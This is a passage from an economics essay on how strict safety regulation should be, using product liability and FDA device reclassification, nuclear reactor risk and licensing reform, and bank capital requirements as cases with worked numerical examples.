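The curve also describes innovation, not welfare. Viscusi pointed out that even where liability leads to safer new products, nobody has the data to tell whether buyers would think the extra safety worth its price. *Product and Occupational Liability* likewise concluded that economists had no precise estimate of how far actual safety was from the optimal level, or in which direction. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, compared the benefits and costs of product liability and judged the case for it weak for a wide range of products. One reason is that buyers pay less for products they know are dangerous, so companies have an incentive to make them safer even if nobody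 can sue.

### Changing who pays

The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied what happened when liability changed, which avoided the problem of comparing different companies at one time. They looked at three kinds of change, affecting doctors, suppliers of materials and device manufacturers.

Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, studied American states that made doctors less liable for malpractice, many by capping the damages that patients could win for non-financial harms such as pain and suffering. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they reported that these caps reduced patenting of medical instruments by about 14 per cent between 1985 and 2005. They explained that doctors buy some devices to reduce the chance of a mistake and therefore of a lawsuit. When lawsuits cost less, doctors have less reason to buy such devices and companies have less reason to invent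 them. Lower liability also makes doctors more willing to try promising but risky devices, though this effect was smaller.

Several checks support this explanation. The fall was much larger in specialties where patients sue often, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and close to zero in fields such as dentistry. Caps had no effect on patents for non-medical measuring instruments. They also did not seem to affect the number of patents of the highest and lowest quality, so the lost inventions were mostly of middling value.

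More liability had the opposite effect on implants. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied what happened after Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 when its implants proved defective. Many patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek's polymer and could afford to pay damages. A leading maker of silicone breast implants went bankrupt in the same period, and patients sued its suppliers too. Other companies that sold materials to implant makers feared they would be sued next.

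An invented example shows why such a supplier might leave the market. A chemical company earns $1 million a year selling a polymer to implant makers and $200 million a year selling it to other industries. If it expects implant lawsuits to cost $5 million a year, it will stop selling to implant makers and lose only half a per cent of its profit. The implant makers may then have no material. The supplier still has nearly as much reason as before to improve its polymers.

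Galasso and Luo found that patents for implants fell by 36 per cent relative to patents for other medical devices, even after they left out jaw and breast implants. The fall began in 1990 and grew as more suppliers withdrew. American implant makers also lost ground to foreign ones, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily. This suggests that a shortage of materials caused the fall, not just patients' loss of confidence in implants. Patenting of polymers did not fall significantly, even at DuPont.

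In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had not helped design or make the implant. Implant patenting began to recover gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but did not subtract the value of preventing any injuries that more implants might have caused. They suggested that something similar could happen in artificial intelligence and robotics, where large companies sell general-purpose inputs to start-ups that could not pay for a major accident.

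Their most recent study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), examined lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves, following 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. During a large group of lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, the companies being sued were about 40 per cent less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new device of the same kind. Applications from other companies selling that kind of device also fell, but by less. Applications for other kinds of device did not fall, and the companies did not patent less. The number of new products recovered soon after the lawsuits ended.

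A company may wait to launch new devices because lawsuits take up its money and its managers' attention. Lawyers also advise caution about redesigning a product during a case, since the injured patients' lawyers may present the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. The devices that companies launched during and after the lawsuits were less likely to be linked to deaths and injuries than earlier ones, and the companies filed more patents related to safety.

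Lawsuits are more common where devices are already causing problems, and those problems might themselves slow new launches. To deal with this, Galasso and Luo used the fact that between 1999 and 2019 the FDA kept some injury reports on 100 kinds of device in a database that it never disclosed to the public. Whether the public could see injury reports strongly affected the chance of a lawsuit but had little to do with a company's plans for new products. Comparisons based on this difference gave the same result as the main analysis.

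### Whether the results form a hump

These studies can be made to fit Viscusi and Moore's curve. Doctors' liability may have been on the rising side, so reducing it reduced innovation. Suppliers of implant materials were far down the falling side, because their possible losses were huge compared with what they earned from implants. Viscusi and Moore's measure, liability cost relative to sales, would be extremely high in such a case.

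But the three studies fit this pattern only loosely. Nobody has put the three changes on one scale of stringency, and the outcomes differ too, since patents fell in two of the studies while only product launches fell in the third. Who is liable may also matter as much as the amount of liability. Implant patenting recovered after Congress protected only the suppliers in 1998, even though implant makers were still liable for their own products. A legislator could not have predicted this recovery from the total amount of liability in the industry alone.

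The slowdown during lawsuits may even have helped patients, if the missing devices were mostly dangerous ones. Galasso and Luo also describe a theoretical model by Chen and Hua in which the relation between liability and safety is U-shaped, the reverse of the usual hump. In that model, companies can make a product safe before selling it or fix problems afterwards. Raising liability strengthens the incentive to do one and weakens the incentive to do the other, so companies invest least in safety before sale when liability is moderate.

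Evidence on safety across the whole economy differs again from the findings above. Viscusi cites a study by Rubin and Shepherd of American states that limited liability between 1981 and 2000. Accidental deaths other than those in motor vehicles fell in these states relative to others, by a total of 24,000 over that period. Viscusi took this as evidence that lower liability makes people safer. However, the figure includes accidents unrelated to defective products, so it is weaker evidence about product liability than the medical-device studies are.

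### Moving devices to lighter review

Device companies answer to both the FDA and the courts. Since 1976, American law has divided medical devices into three classes by risk.

| Class | What a company must normally do before selling | Average cost of FDA requirements |
|---|---|---|
| III (high risk) | Prove safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical trials | $75 million |
| II (moderate risk) | Show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale | $24 million, with a ten-month delay |
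| I (low risk) | Register its factory, in most cases | Small |

The cost estimates come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies, which had some reason to exaggerate them. The FDA puts a completely new kind of device in Class III by default and may move it to a lower class as evidence accumulates.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) estimates the effect of premarket review by studying two groups of devices that the FDA moved to a lower class. The first is 12 types of device, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. The second is a larger group, including ventilator tubing, that it moved from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998. Companies found the timing hard to predict. The FDA took ten years to announce the change for contact lenses, partly because the key evidence was in companies' confidential applications.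 The unpredictable timing makes it less likely that the FDA was simply responding to a burst of invention.

Rogers compared the reclassified devices with three other groups: similar devices that the FDA reclassified later, devices that treat the same problems, and devices with a similar record before the change. Extended-wear contact lenses, for example, stayed in Class III and served as a comparison for daily-wear lenses. The table gives the estimates from the comparison Rogers prefers, with devices that had a similar record. Each figure is for one type of device in one year.

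| Outcome | Class III to II: average before | Estimated change | Class II to I: average before | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | – | – |
| Reported hospitalizations | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.9 | 0.21 | −0.4 |

Moving from strict to moderate review raised patents by about 140 per cent and new devices by about 315 per cent. The new patents also received two to three times as many citations as earlier ones, so companies were not just filing trivial inventions. Companies with the least experience of FDA approval increased their submissions by about 850 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for the most experienced. Rogers linked patents to devices by keyword search, which also picked up related technologies such as drugs. Excluding these cut the estimated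 number of extra patents by about a third, but the increase was still large.

The move from moderate to minimal review had a smaller effect. Patents rose by about 60 per cent, but in the preferred comparison the increase could have been due to chance. More new companies entered, and the prices of medical procedures that used the devices fell by more than a quarter. When human experts, rather than a language model, matched devices to procedures, the estimated fall in prices was about half as large.

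Innovation therefore rose each time the FDA relaxed its rules, with no sign of a peak at moderate review. But the two steps involved different devices, so they cannot be joined into one curve. Galasso and Luo also cite research by Grennan and Town on coronary stents, which hold open blocked arteries. It suggests that strict testing can help a new product by reassuring the doctors who decide whether to use it. If so, innovation in novel devices may peak at a stricter level of regulation than innovation in contact lenses.

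### Did the devices become safer?

Rogers concludes that serious injuries did not rise after the move from Class III to II and that they fell after the move from Class II to I. The evidence for the first conclusion is weak. Reported hospitalizations rose from a very low starting point by about three a year for each type of device. This estimate was similar against all three comparison groups but statistically significant only in the preferred comparison. Some of the increase must reflect wider use, since companies were launching about four times as many new devices. Rogers could not adjust for this because only three of the 12 device types could be linked to records of medical procedures. The data are compatible with both no change and a substantial increase in the risk to each patient.

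The fall in injuries after the move from Class II to Class I looks clearer, but the estimate is a drop of 1.8 hospitalizations a year from an average of 0.14. Since a count cannot fall below zero, this makes sense only if reported hospitalizations rose much less for the deregulated devices than for the comparison devices.

Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, suggested a possible explanation for this in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier version of Rogers's paper. The FDA's injury database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, the year the first large group of devices moved from Class II to Class I, and reports then became much more common for many devices. Because there were few reports before 1996, similar trends in that period are weak evidence that the two groups' trends would have stayed similar afterwards. Fiedler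 also asked why the FDA had put the comparison devices in a different class to begin with if they were alike.

In later checks, Rogers found that serious reports from people other than manufacturers, which the 1996 change did not affect, also fell after deregulation. So did serious reports per procedure for the 15 device types where Rogers could count procedures. Recalls of deregulated devices eventually fell by about half compared with similar devices, but the gap opened only about seven years after deregulation. The recall data start in 2000, so they cannot show whether the two groups had similar trends before deregulation. Injury reports on devices are incomplete, like those on drugs, but because these measures agree, deregulation is unlikely to have made this group of devices much more dangerous.

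### Liability as a substitute for review

Rogers offers two explanations for why lighter review could go with fewer injuries. One is that deregulation increased companies' liability. In the 1990s, a company that had cleared a Class II device with the FDA could often argue in court that federal clearance protected it from lawsuits under state law, but a company selling a Class I device had no such defence. Moving a device from Class II to Class I therefore removed a review before sale and increased the threat of lawsuits after sale. Rogers's estimates for these devices measure the effect of replacing one kind of stringency with another, rather than reducing stringency overall.

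In a later round of deregulation, in 2015, the FDA freed more than 200 other Class II device types from review, but most of these already had no protection from lawsuits. Rogers found no significant change in hospitalizations, deaths or recalls linked to these devices. This supports the idea that the earlier improvement came from liability rather than deregulation itself. It also suggests that the review had been adding little measurable safety for these devices.

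The timing of the earlier round complicates this explanation. In 1996 the Supreme Court weakened the legal protection of Class II devices in general, so the reclassified devices would have lost some of it anyway. Some of the safety gain that Rogers attributes to deregulation may therefore be due to the court's ruling.

In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that FDA approval of a Class III device after the strictest review blocks many lawsuits under state law. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over these devices fell afterwards. American law therefore partly substitutes review for liability, and measuring only one of them will misstate how strict the whole system is.

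Liability can replace review only if companies can pay for the harm they do. A company whose assets are smaller than the harm it could cause is judgment-proof, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986. Suppose a device has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a $300,000 safety feature would halve that chance. The feature is worth buying because it prevents $500,000 of expected harm. A company with $200 million in assets would buy it, since it would have to pay the full damages. A company with $10 million in assets can lose at most $10 million, so the feature saves it only $50,000 in expected damages. It will not buy the feature, and larger damages awards would not change that. In this example, only companies with at least $60 million in assets would have enough reason to buy it.

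Rogers's results by company size fit this account. After deregulation, the largest companies became more than 150 per cent more likely to patent a safety improvement, while smaller ones responded less and reduced their serious injuries by less. Rogers could compare only publicly listed companies, which leaves out the start-ups most likely to be judgment-proof. The comparison therefore misses companies like Vitek. When Vitek went bankrupt, the losses from its implants fell on patients and on suppliers that had not designed them.

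Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance. The insurer would pay for the harm, so it would charge more for dangerous products and could insist on safety measures or on prompt reporting of accidents. In the example, a company with insurance for the full $100 million would save up to $500,000 in premiums by adding the feature, if the insurer could check that it worked. The insurer would also need to estimate the risk, which is hard for a product without a record of accidents.

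Rogers's other explanation is that the devices were mature. Once companies and regulators know how a type of device fails, they can write standards to prevent those failures, and a full review of each new version adds little. Rogers tested this using the age of each type when the FDA reclassified it. On the fitted trend, moving a type from Class III to II made its injury reports more serious if the type was less than about 30 years old and less serious if it was older. For moves from Class II to I, the dividing line was about 63 years. Rogers estimates that more than 80 per cent of current Class III types and a quarter of Class II types have passed these ages.

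These thresholds are too uncertain to use as a rule. Few device types moved from Class III to II. For moves from Class II to I, the trend with age could easily have been chance when Rogers used the number of serious injuries instead of their share of all reports. Rogers relied partly on a language model to date the devices, and its dates agreed only moderately well with hand-checked ones. The thresholds also involve a trade-off, because moving devices out of Class III increased innovation most for the younger types, where the risk to patients was also highest.

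The FDA reclassified devices that it already considered relatively safe, so even a perfect estimate would apply only to similar devices. Fiedler thought the results for the strictest class probably would not apply to the devices that remained in it. A start-up with a new kind of device has neither of the safeguards that Rogers identified, because nobody yet knows how the device might fail and the company could not pay for a large accident.

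## Nuclear power and the regulation of rare accidents

Unlike a new medical device, nuclear power has a safety record of about seventy years. But serious accidents are so rare that counting them is a poor way to tell whether a safety rule works. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a benchmark of less than one chance in 10,000 per year that a reactor's core, which holds the fuel, will suffer severe damage. If all 95 American reactors had exactly a one-in-10,000 risk, such an accident would happen about once in 105 years. If they were five times as dangerous, one would happen about every 21 years, and most decades would still pass without any. Regulators therefore have to rely mainly on calculations of risk.

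### Choosing an acceptable risk

The law that governs American reactors, passed in 1954, requires "adequate protection" of the public but does not define it. At first, regulators imagined the worst accident they thought credible and required designs that could contain it, without estimating how likely it was. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history, no method for estimating the overall risk of a reactor existed until 1975. In 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the NRC's expert advisory committee urged it to adopt numerical goals. It did so in 1986:

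- For the average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of dying from cancer because of the plant should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

If other accidents kill five people in 10,000 each year, for example, the first goal allows five in 10 million.

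Because these risks are hard to calculate, engineers mostly use two simpler targets. One is the benchmark for core damage, and the other is that the containment (the airtight steel and concrete building around the reactor) should fail in no more than one core-damage accident in ten. The 1986 policy also suggested that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of operation. NRC staff later found that this guideline was several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent, and in 1993 the agency stopped trying to define a large release.

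The 0.1 per cent figure is a judgement about what the public should accept, not the result of weighing costs against benefits. The advisory committee's 1980 proposal came closer to a welfare optimum. Beyond a basic level of safety, it would have required improvements that cost less than $1 million for each delayed cancer death prevented, or $5 million for each early death. It also gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so 1,000 early deaths in one accident would count as about 4,000.

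The NRC left the cost limits out of its final goals, but it does weigh costs when it tightens rules for existing plants. It can require whatever is needed for adequate protection, regardless of cost. Any further requirement must increase safety substantially and be worth what it costs. Shapiro and Walker applied the same kind of test to air pollution, but the NRC has no market price or death statistics to use. The final goals also set no limit on contaminated land or economic loss, which made up much of the damage from the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, where a tsunami caused three reactors to melt down.

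### Adding up the paths to an accident

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to judge whether a plant meets the targets. They list the events that could start an accident, work out which safety systems would then have to fail, and multiply the probabilities along each path.

Suppose that a plant loses its outside electricity supply 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. It has two emergency diesel generators, each of which fails to start 5 per cent of the time. If both fail, workers restore power too late to save the core one time in ten. The yearly chance of core damage along this path is

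0.03 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0000075

or about one in 133,000. Engineers do this for every path they can think of and add up the results, which gives the core-damage frequency. Multiplying each path by the chance that the containment also fails gives the frequency of a release.

The calculation assumes that the two generators fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that a single cause, such as a flood, disables both. The chance that both fail then rises from 0.25 to about 1.25 per cent, so the risk along this path becomes about five times as high. At Fukushima the tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators at once.

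The NRC's advisory committee warned in 1987 that nobody could calculate risk precisely, because data vary, engineers understand some physical processes poorly and every analysis leaves something out. The agency therefore uses its safety goals to judge its rules in general, not to decide whether individual plants are safe enough. In a sample of risk assessments it reviewed in 1990, the calculated risks were lower than the goals allowed. The commissioners wrote that this "may or may not reflect excessive conservatism in regulations". They could not tell whether the rules were too strict or the calculations underestimated the risk.

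### Learning from near misses

Regulators can check these calculations against precursor events, which are failures or near misses that could have led to an accident. Plants must report safety problems to the NRC, whose analysts estimate how close each one came to damaging the core. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, faulty equipment counts as a precursor if it raised the chance of core damage by at least one in a million. If something disrupted the plant's operation, such as a power failure, the threshold can be higher, depending on the plant.

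Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, describes one event that counted as an accident precursor and one that did not. In July 2024, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost outside power and shut down automatically. Analysts put the chance of core damage at four in a million, which was high enough to count. In March of that year, a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caught fire, and operators had to adjust the flow of cooling water by hand. Analysts put the chance of core damage at six in a million, but the event did not count because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million.

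From 2015 to 2024, analysts identified 74 precursors, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. These provide far more information than the number of core-damage accidents, which was zero. But two of the 74, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk, so even this measure depends heavily on rare events. Failures of emergency generators became more common, with 16 in three years, matching the previous record.

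Hunter took the lack of a rising trend as a sign that the NRC's oversight was effective. But the trend would look the same if the rules were much stricter than necessary, or if plants were safe mainly because their owners wanted to avoid expensive breakdowns. The scores also come from the same kind of model as the original risk assessments, so if engineers have overlooked a path to an accident, an event that brings a plant closer to that accident may get a low score.

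There is some evidence that owners' incentives affect safety. After several American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. The utilities had sold power at regulated prices, but the new owners had to earn their money in the market, and some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to compare plants before and after the sales and found that safety improved while generation increased. A likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing during an unplanned shutdown, so the maintenance that prevents shutdowns also pays for itself. The sales did not change the NRC's safety rules, which suggests that safety can sometimes improve without stricter rules. But common safety problems are a limited guide to rare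 disasters, and an owner has much less incentive to prevent damage that it would not have to pay for.

### How often large accidents happen

Another approach is to estimate risk from the world's accident record instead of from reactor engineering. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, covers 216 accidents and incidents and measures each by its cost in dollars. It estimates that with 388 reactors in operation, there is a 50 per cent chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years.

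If the risk is constant, this works out at one such event per 34,000 to 84,000 years of reactor operation. The NRC's two working targets together imply one release per 100,000 years, and the 1986 guideline was one large release per million years. The world's reactors have therefore had releases at about 1.2 to 3 times the rate the targets allow, and 12 to 30 times the rate the guideline allows. The comparison is rough, since the record includes old Soviet designs and the targets are for American plants.

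Some engineering estimates of nuclear accident risk have been far too optimistic. Hofert and Wüthrich (2013), in *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents*, cite estimates that put the yearly chance of a loss above $8 billion at one in 100 million. Even if that is the chance for each reactor, we would expect only about 0.0002 such losses in the world's roughly 20,000 years of reactor operation. Chernobyl and Fukushima each cost far more than $8 billion.

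Accident statistics have a different weakness because they depend on a few huge losses. A related study by the researchers who compiled the 216 events found that events costing more than $20 million became much less frequent after Chernobyl in 1986 and have since stayed at about one a year worldwide. But the distribution of losses has a heavy tail. A loss ten times as large is about 28 per cent as likely, so each tenfold size range adds about 2.8 times as much to the expected total as the range below it. The average cost of an accident therefore depends mostly on how bad the worst possible accident could be, which nobody knows from experience.

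The risk is also not the same everywhere. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, a later study of many more precursors, attributes 95 per cent of the risk to external factors. It estimates that designs that deal with these factors could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years.

### Why American reactors became so expensive

American reactors became more expensive as more were built, although companies usually get better at building something with practice. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, studied 107 plants and found that the cost of building one more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Design changes don't fully explain this, because in three of the four most common designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

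Between 1976 and 1987, 72 per cent of the increase in the cost of building nuclear plants came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. In 1988, the government's database of energy costs listed reasons including new safety rules, designs that kept changing to meet them, rework, inspections and low morale. Much of this expense came from changing the rules during construction, so a strict rule that stayed the same might have cost considerably less.

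To estimate the share due to safety rules, Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the containment building, whose direct construction cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 per cent of the increase to safety staff and procedures that slowed work on site, about 30 per cent to research and redesign, and the remaining 40 per cent to declining performance that no rule required. Workers in one set of interviews were unproductive for three-quarters of their scheduled hours, mostly because of poor management, missing tools and materials, and overcrowding.

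The 30 per cent attributed to safety rules is a share of the rise in only the containment's cost, and the containment's direct cost was only 3 to 4 per cent of the cost of a plant. The researchers also had to use their judgement to divide a single fall in productivity among several causes. The true share for safety could be larger, because they counted the newer containment's thicker steel shell as redesign. The shell is five times as thick partly so that it can cool the reactor in an emergency without an operator's help.

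Comparing countries is another way to test whether rising costs were inevitable. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and fell in some periods. They concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus linked the American increase to construction delays after Three Mile Island.

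Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that the study's data were selected to suit its conclusion and that it used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. The second objection matters particularly for measuring the cost of regulation, because delay is one of the main ways strict rules raise costs. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that interest made up about 35 per cent of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65 per cent for those begun in the mid-1970s. At those rates, a plant with an overnight cost of $100 million would have cost $154 million if begun in the mid-1960s and $286 million if begun in the mid-1970s.

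Neither side isolated the effect of safety rules from other differences between countries, such as how many companies build reactors, how much they standardize designs and how much governments support the industry. The evidence supports the view that regulation raised costs in the United States, but it does not support any particular estimate of the increase.

### What closing reactors cost

After the Fukushima accident, Germany shut ten of its 17 reactors between 2011 and 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) used hourly data on power plants to estimate what would have happened without the closures. They found that coal-fired power and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and that the phase-out cost €3–8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from the extra coal killed people. An earlier version of the study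 estimated about 1,100 such deaths a year.

Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima accident and burned more imported fuel, which made electricity more expensive. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people then used less electricity and that more of them died in very cold weather. It estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in the 21 largest cities, which have 28 per cent of the population. The evacuation around Fukushima caused about 1,230 deaths. As with slow drug approval, nobody can identify the individual victims of the shutdown.

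*Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) gives a much larger estimate, which covers reactors that were never built. It calculates that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths by replacing coal and gas if it had kept growing and getting cheaper at its early pace. This assumes that trends from the 1950s and 1960s would have continued for another four decades, which few technologies manage. The estimate also does not show that regulation ended those trends.

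### Can these figures locate an optimum?

The accident statistics allow a test of whether Germany's closures were worthwhile. At the rates Wheatley and colleagues estimated, ten reactors have a combined 0.012 to 0.03 per cent chance a year of an accident on the scale of Fukushima. If such an accident costs €200 billion, a round figure close to official Japanese estimates, closing them avoids an expected loss of €24–60 million a year. Allowing for a heavy tail of accidents up to 50 times as costly as Fukushima raises this to €160–400 million. Even the highest figure is less than a seventh of the lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost.

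Closing these reactors therefore looks like a serious mistake, unless their risk was many times the world average. But closure is the most extreme form of stringency, and knowing that it is too strict doesn't much help a regulator decide how thick a containment should be. To decide that, the regulator has to estimate the value of making a rule slightly stricter.

Suppose a new requirement would halve the chance of a Fukushima-scale accident at one reactor and would cost €1 million a year.

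| Source of the accident rate | Accidents per million reactor-years | Yearly value of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| World record, high estimate | 30 | €3 million |
| World record, low estimate | 12 | €1.2 million |
| NRC's two working targets | 10 | €1 million |
| NRC's 1986 guideline | 1 | €0.1 million |

The requirement is worth three times its cost in the top row of the table and a tenth of its cost in the bottom row. A regulator would reject it if they trusted a plant's favorable risk assessment, but impose it if they trusted the world's accident record. Accounting for the heavy tail could make its value several times higher in every row. Shapiro and Walker found that the benefits of air pollution regulation were so far above the costs that errors in their estimates hardly mattered, but in nuclear safety the uncertainty about accidents is large enough to change whether a requirement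 is worth its cost. The evidence shows that very lax and very strict policies are both costly, but not which policy between them is best.

### The American licensing reform

The United States is loosening some of its nuclear rules despite this uncertainty. In May 2025 President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Trump wants to quadruple nuclear generation, partly to supply data centres.

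The first final rules came in the autumn of 2026, and they mainly change procedure:

- Applicants can use test data from reactors that the energy and defence departments have tried out. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes this as the first major change to reactor regulations under the order.
- Hearings on disputed applications, which often took years, should end within about a year, or six months in the simplest cases. They will run alongside the technical review instead of after it, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).
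- The advisory committee that first proposed numerical safety goals will concentrate on new designs and important safety questions, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports.

The NRC says that applicants must still meet the same safety standards. Starting hearings earlier could save interest without making any reactor less safe. The deadlines are more worrying, because drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems. This pattern may not carry over to reactors, but reviewers under pressure to finish could make similar mistakes with an unfamiliar reactor.

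Other proposals go further. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page rewrite of the licensing rules. In July, the NRC also proposed dropping the principle that plants must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", while retaining its maximum doses. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports the agency's argument that those maximums are already well below the levels associated with health effects. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would remove ambiguity without lowering the standard.

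The old principle is itself a way of looking for an optimum, because it requires weighing each further reduction in dose against the trouble of achieving it. Suppose that 1,000 workers each receive 10 millisieverts of radiation a year, a fifth of the American limit, and that better shielding would halve this. If cancer risk is proportional to dose, as is usually assumed, with one extra death for every 20 sieverts spread over a population, the shielding would prevent one death every four years. If a life is worth $10 million, the shielding is worth $2.5 million a year, but it is worth nothing if doses this low do no harm. The case for the change therefore depends on the health effects of low doses, or on evidence that plants have been spending much more than such reductions are worth. The NRC promises greater clarity, but that is not evidence on either point.

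The existing fleet gives a good baseline for measuring the reform. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that 90 of the 95 reactors received the NRC's highest safety rating for 2025. But Nieh expects little to change at these plants, and the precursor programme tracks only reactors already running, so it cannot detect any effect of faster licensing on safety until the new reactors have operated for several years.

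## Bank capital requirements and rare financial crises

Banking crises, like reactor accidents, are rare and expensive, but enough have happened for economists to estimate how often they occur and what they cost. Central banks have used these estimates to calculate the best level for one safety rule, the capital requirement, and at least one central bank has based its requirement on the result.

### What capital does

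A bank's capital is the part of its funding that can absorb losses. Suppose a bank has lent £100, using £95 from depositors and other lenders and £5 from its shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay £3, the shareholders' stake shrinks to £2 and nobody else loses anything. If borrowers fail to repay £6, the bank owes more than it owns. Depositors rush to withdraw their money if they suspect this has happened, and other banks cut their own lending to protect themselves. A capital requirement sets a minimum for the shareholders' stake, so that a bank can take bigger losses before depositors and other banks react this way.

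Regulators usually set the requirement as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer loans count for less. If a bank has £1,000 billion of assets that count on average for 30 per cent of their value, its risk-weighted assets are £300 billion. A 13 per cent requirement means £39 billion of capital, or 3.9 per cent of the bank's total assets.

The percentage in a capital requirement doesn't fully show how strict it is, because the capital required also depends on how assets are risk-weighted. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the average risk weight at major British banks has fallen by 7.5 percentage points since the start of 2016, so a 14 per cent requirement now demands about £60 billion less capital than it would have at the old weights. The Bank thinks requirements should fall when banks hold safer assets, but some of the banks'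 growth has been in complex, opaque lending whose risk is hard to measure.

Capital costs banks more than deposits because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do. In 2015 the Bank assumed a gap of 10 percentage points. On a £100 loan that counts in full, one extra percentage point of capital replaces £1 of debt with £1 of shareholders' money, which costs the bank 10p more a year. If the bank passes this on, the interest rate on the loan rises by 0.1 percentage points. *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital* (2010), by the Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, assumes that more expensive loans lower the level of output but not its growth rate.

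The cost to society is probably smaller than the 10p suggests. A bank with more capital is safer, so investors accept a lower return, an effect called the Modigliani-Miller offset. Companies can usually deduct interest but not dividends from their taxable profits, so a bank that replaces debt with shareholders' money pays more tax. This is a cost to the bank but not to society, because the government receives the money. *Optimal Bank Capital* (Miles, Yang and Marcheggiano) separates these private costs from the social ones. It also points out that even a perfect estimate of the costs cannot give the best level of capital without an estimate of the benefits.

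### Working out the optimum

The benefit of raising the capital requirement by one percentage point is the fall in the yearly chance of a crisis multiplied by what a crisis costs. The cost is the output lost each year because loans become more expensive. As with air pollution rules, the best requirement is where the two are equal. This only approximates the welfare optimum, because the calculation counts lost output but not, for example, the distress of people who lose their homes.

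This simplified example uses round, invented numbers. With capital at 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets, the chance of a crisis is 4 per cent a year, and every two extra percentage points of capital halve it. Each extra point costs 0.1 per cent of GDP a year, close to the median of 0.09 per cent from a set of economic models used to assess the Basel reforms. A crisis costs half a year's GDP in total.

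Raising the capital requirement from 8 to 10 per cent cuts the annual chance of a crisis by two percentage points. If a crisis costs half a year's GDP, that is worth 1 per cent of GDP a year, and each two-point increase in the requirement costs 0.2 per cent. Going from 10 to 12 per cent is worth 0.5 per cent, and going from 12 to 14 per cent is worth 0.25 per cent, just above the cost. Going from 14 to 16 per cent is worth only 0.125 per cent, so the regulator should stop at about 14. The table gives the net gain over a requirement of 8 per cent, as a percentage of GDP a year, for this crisis cost and two others.

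| Capital requirement | Yearly chance of a crisis | Crisis costs 20% of a year's GDP | Crisis costs 50% | Crisis costs 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 2% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 12% | 1% | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.60 |
| 14% | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.15 | 2.90 |
| 16% | 0.25% | −0.05 | 1.08 | 2.95 |
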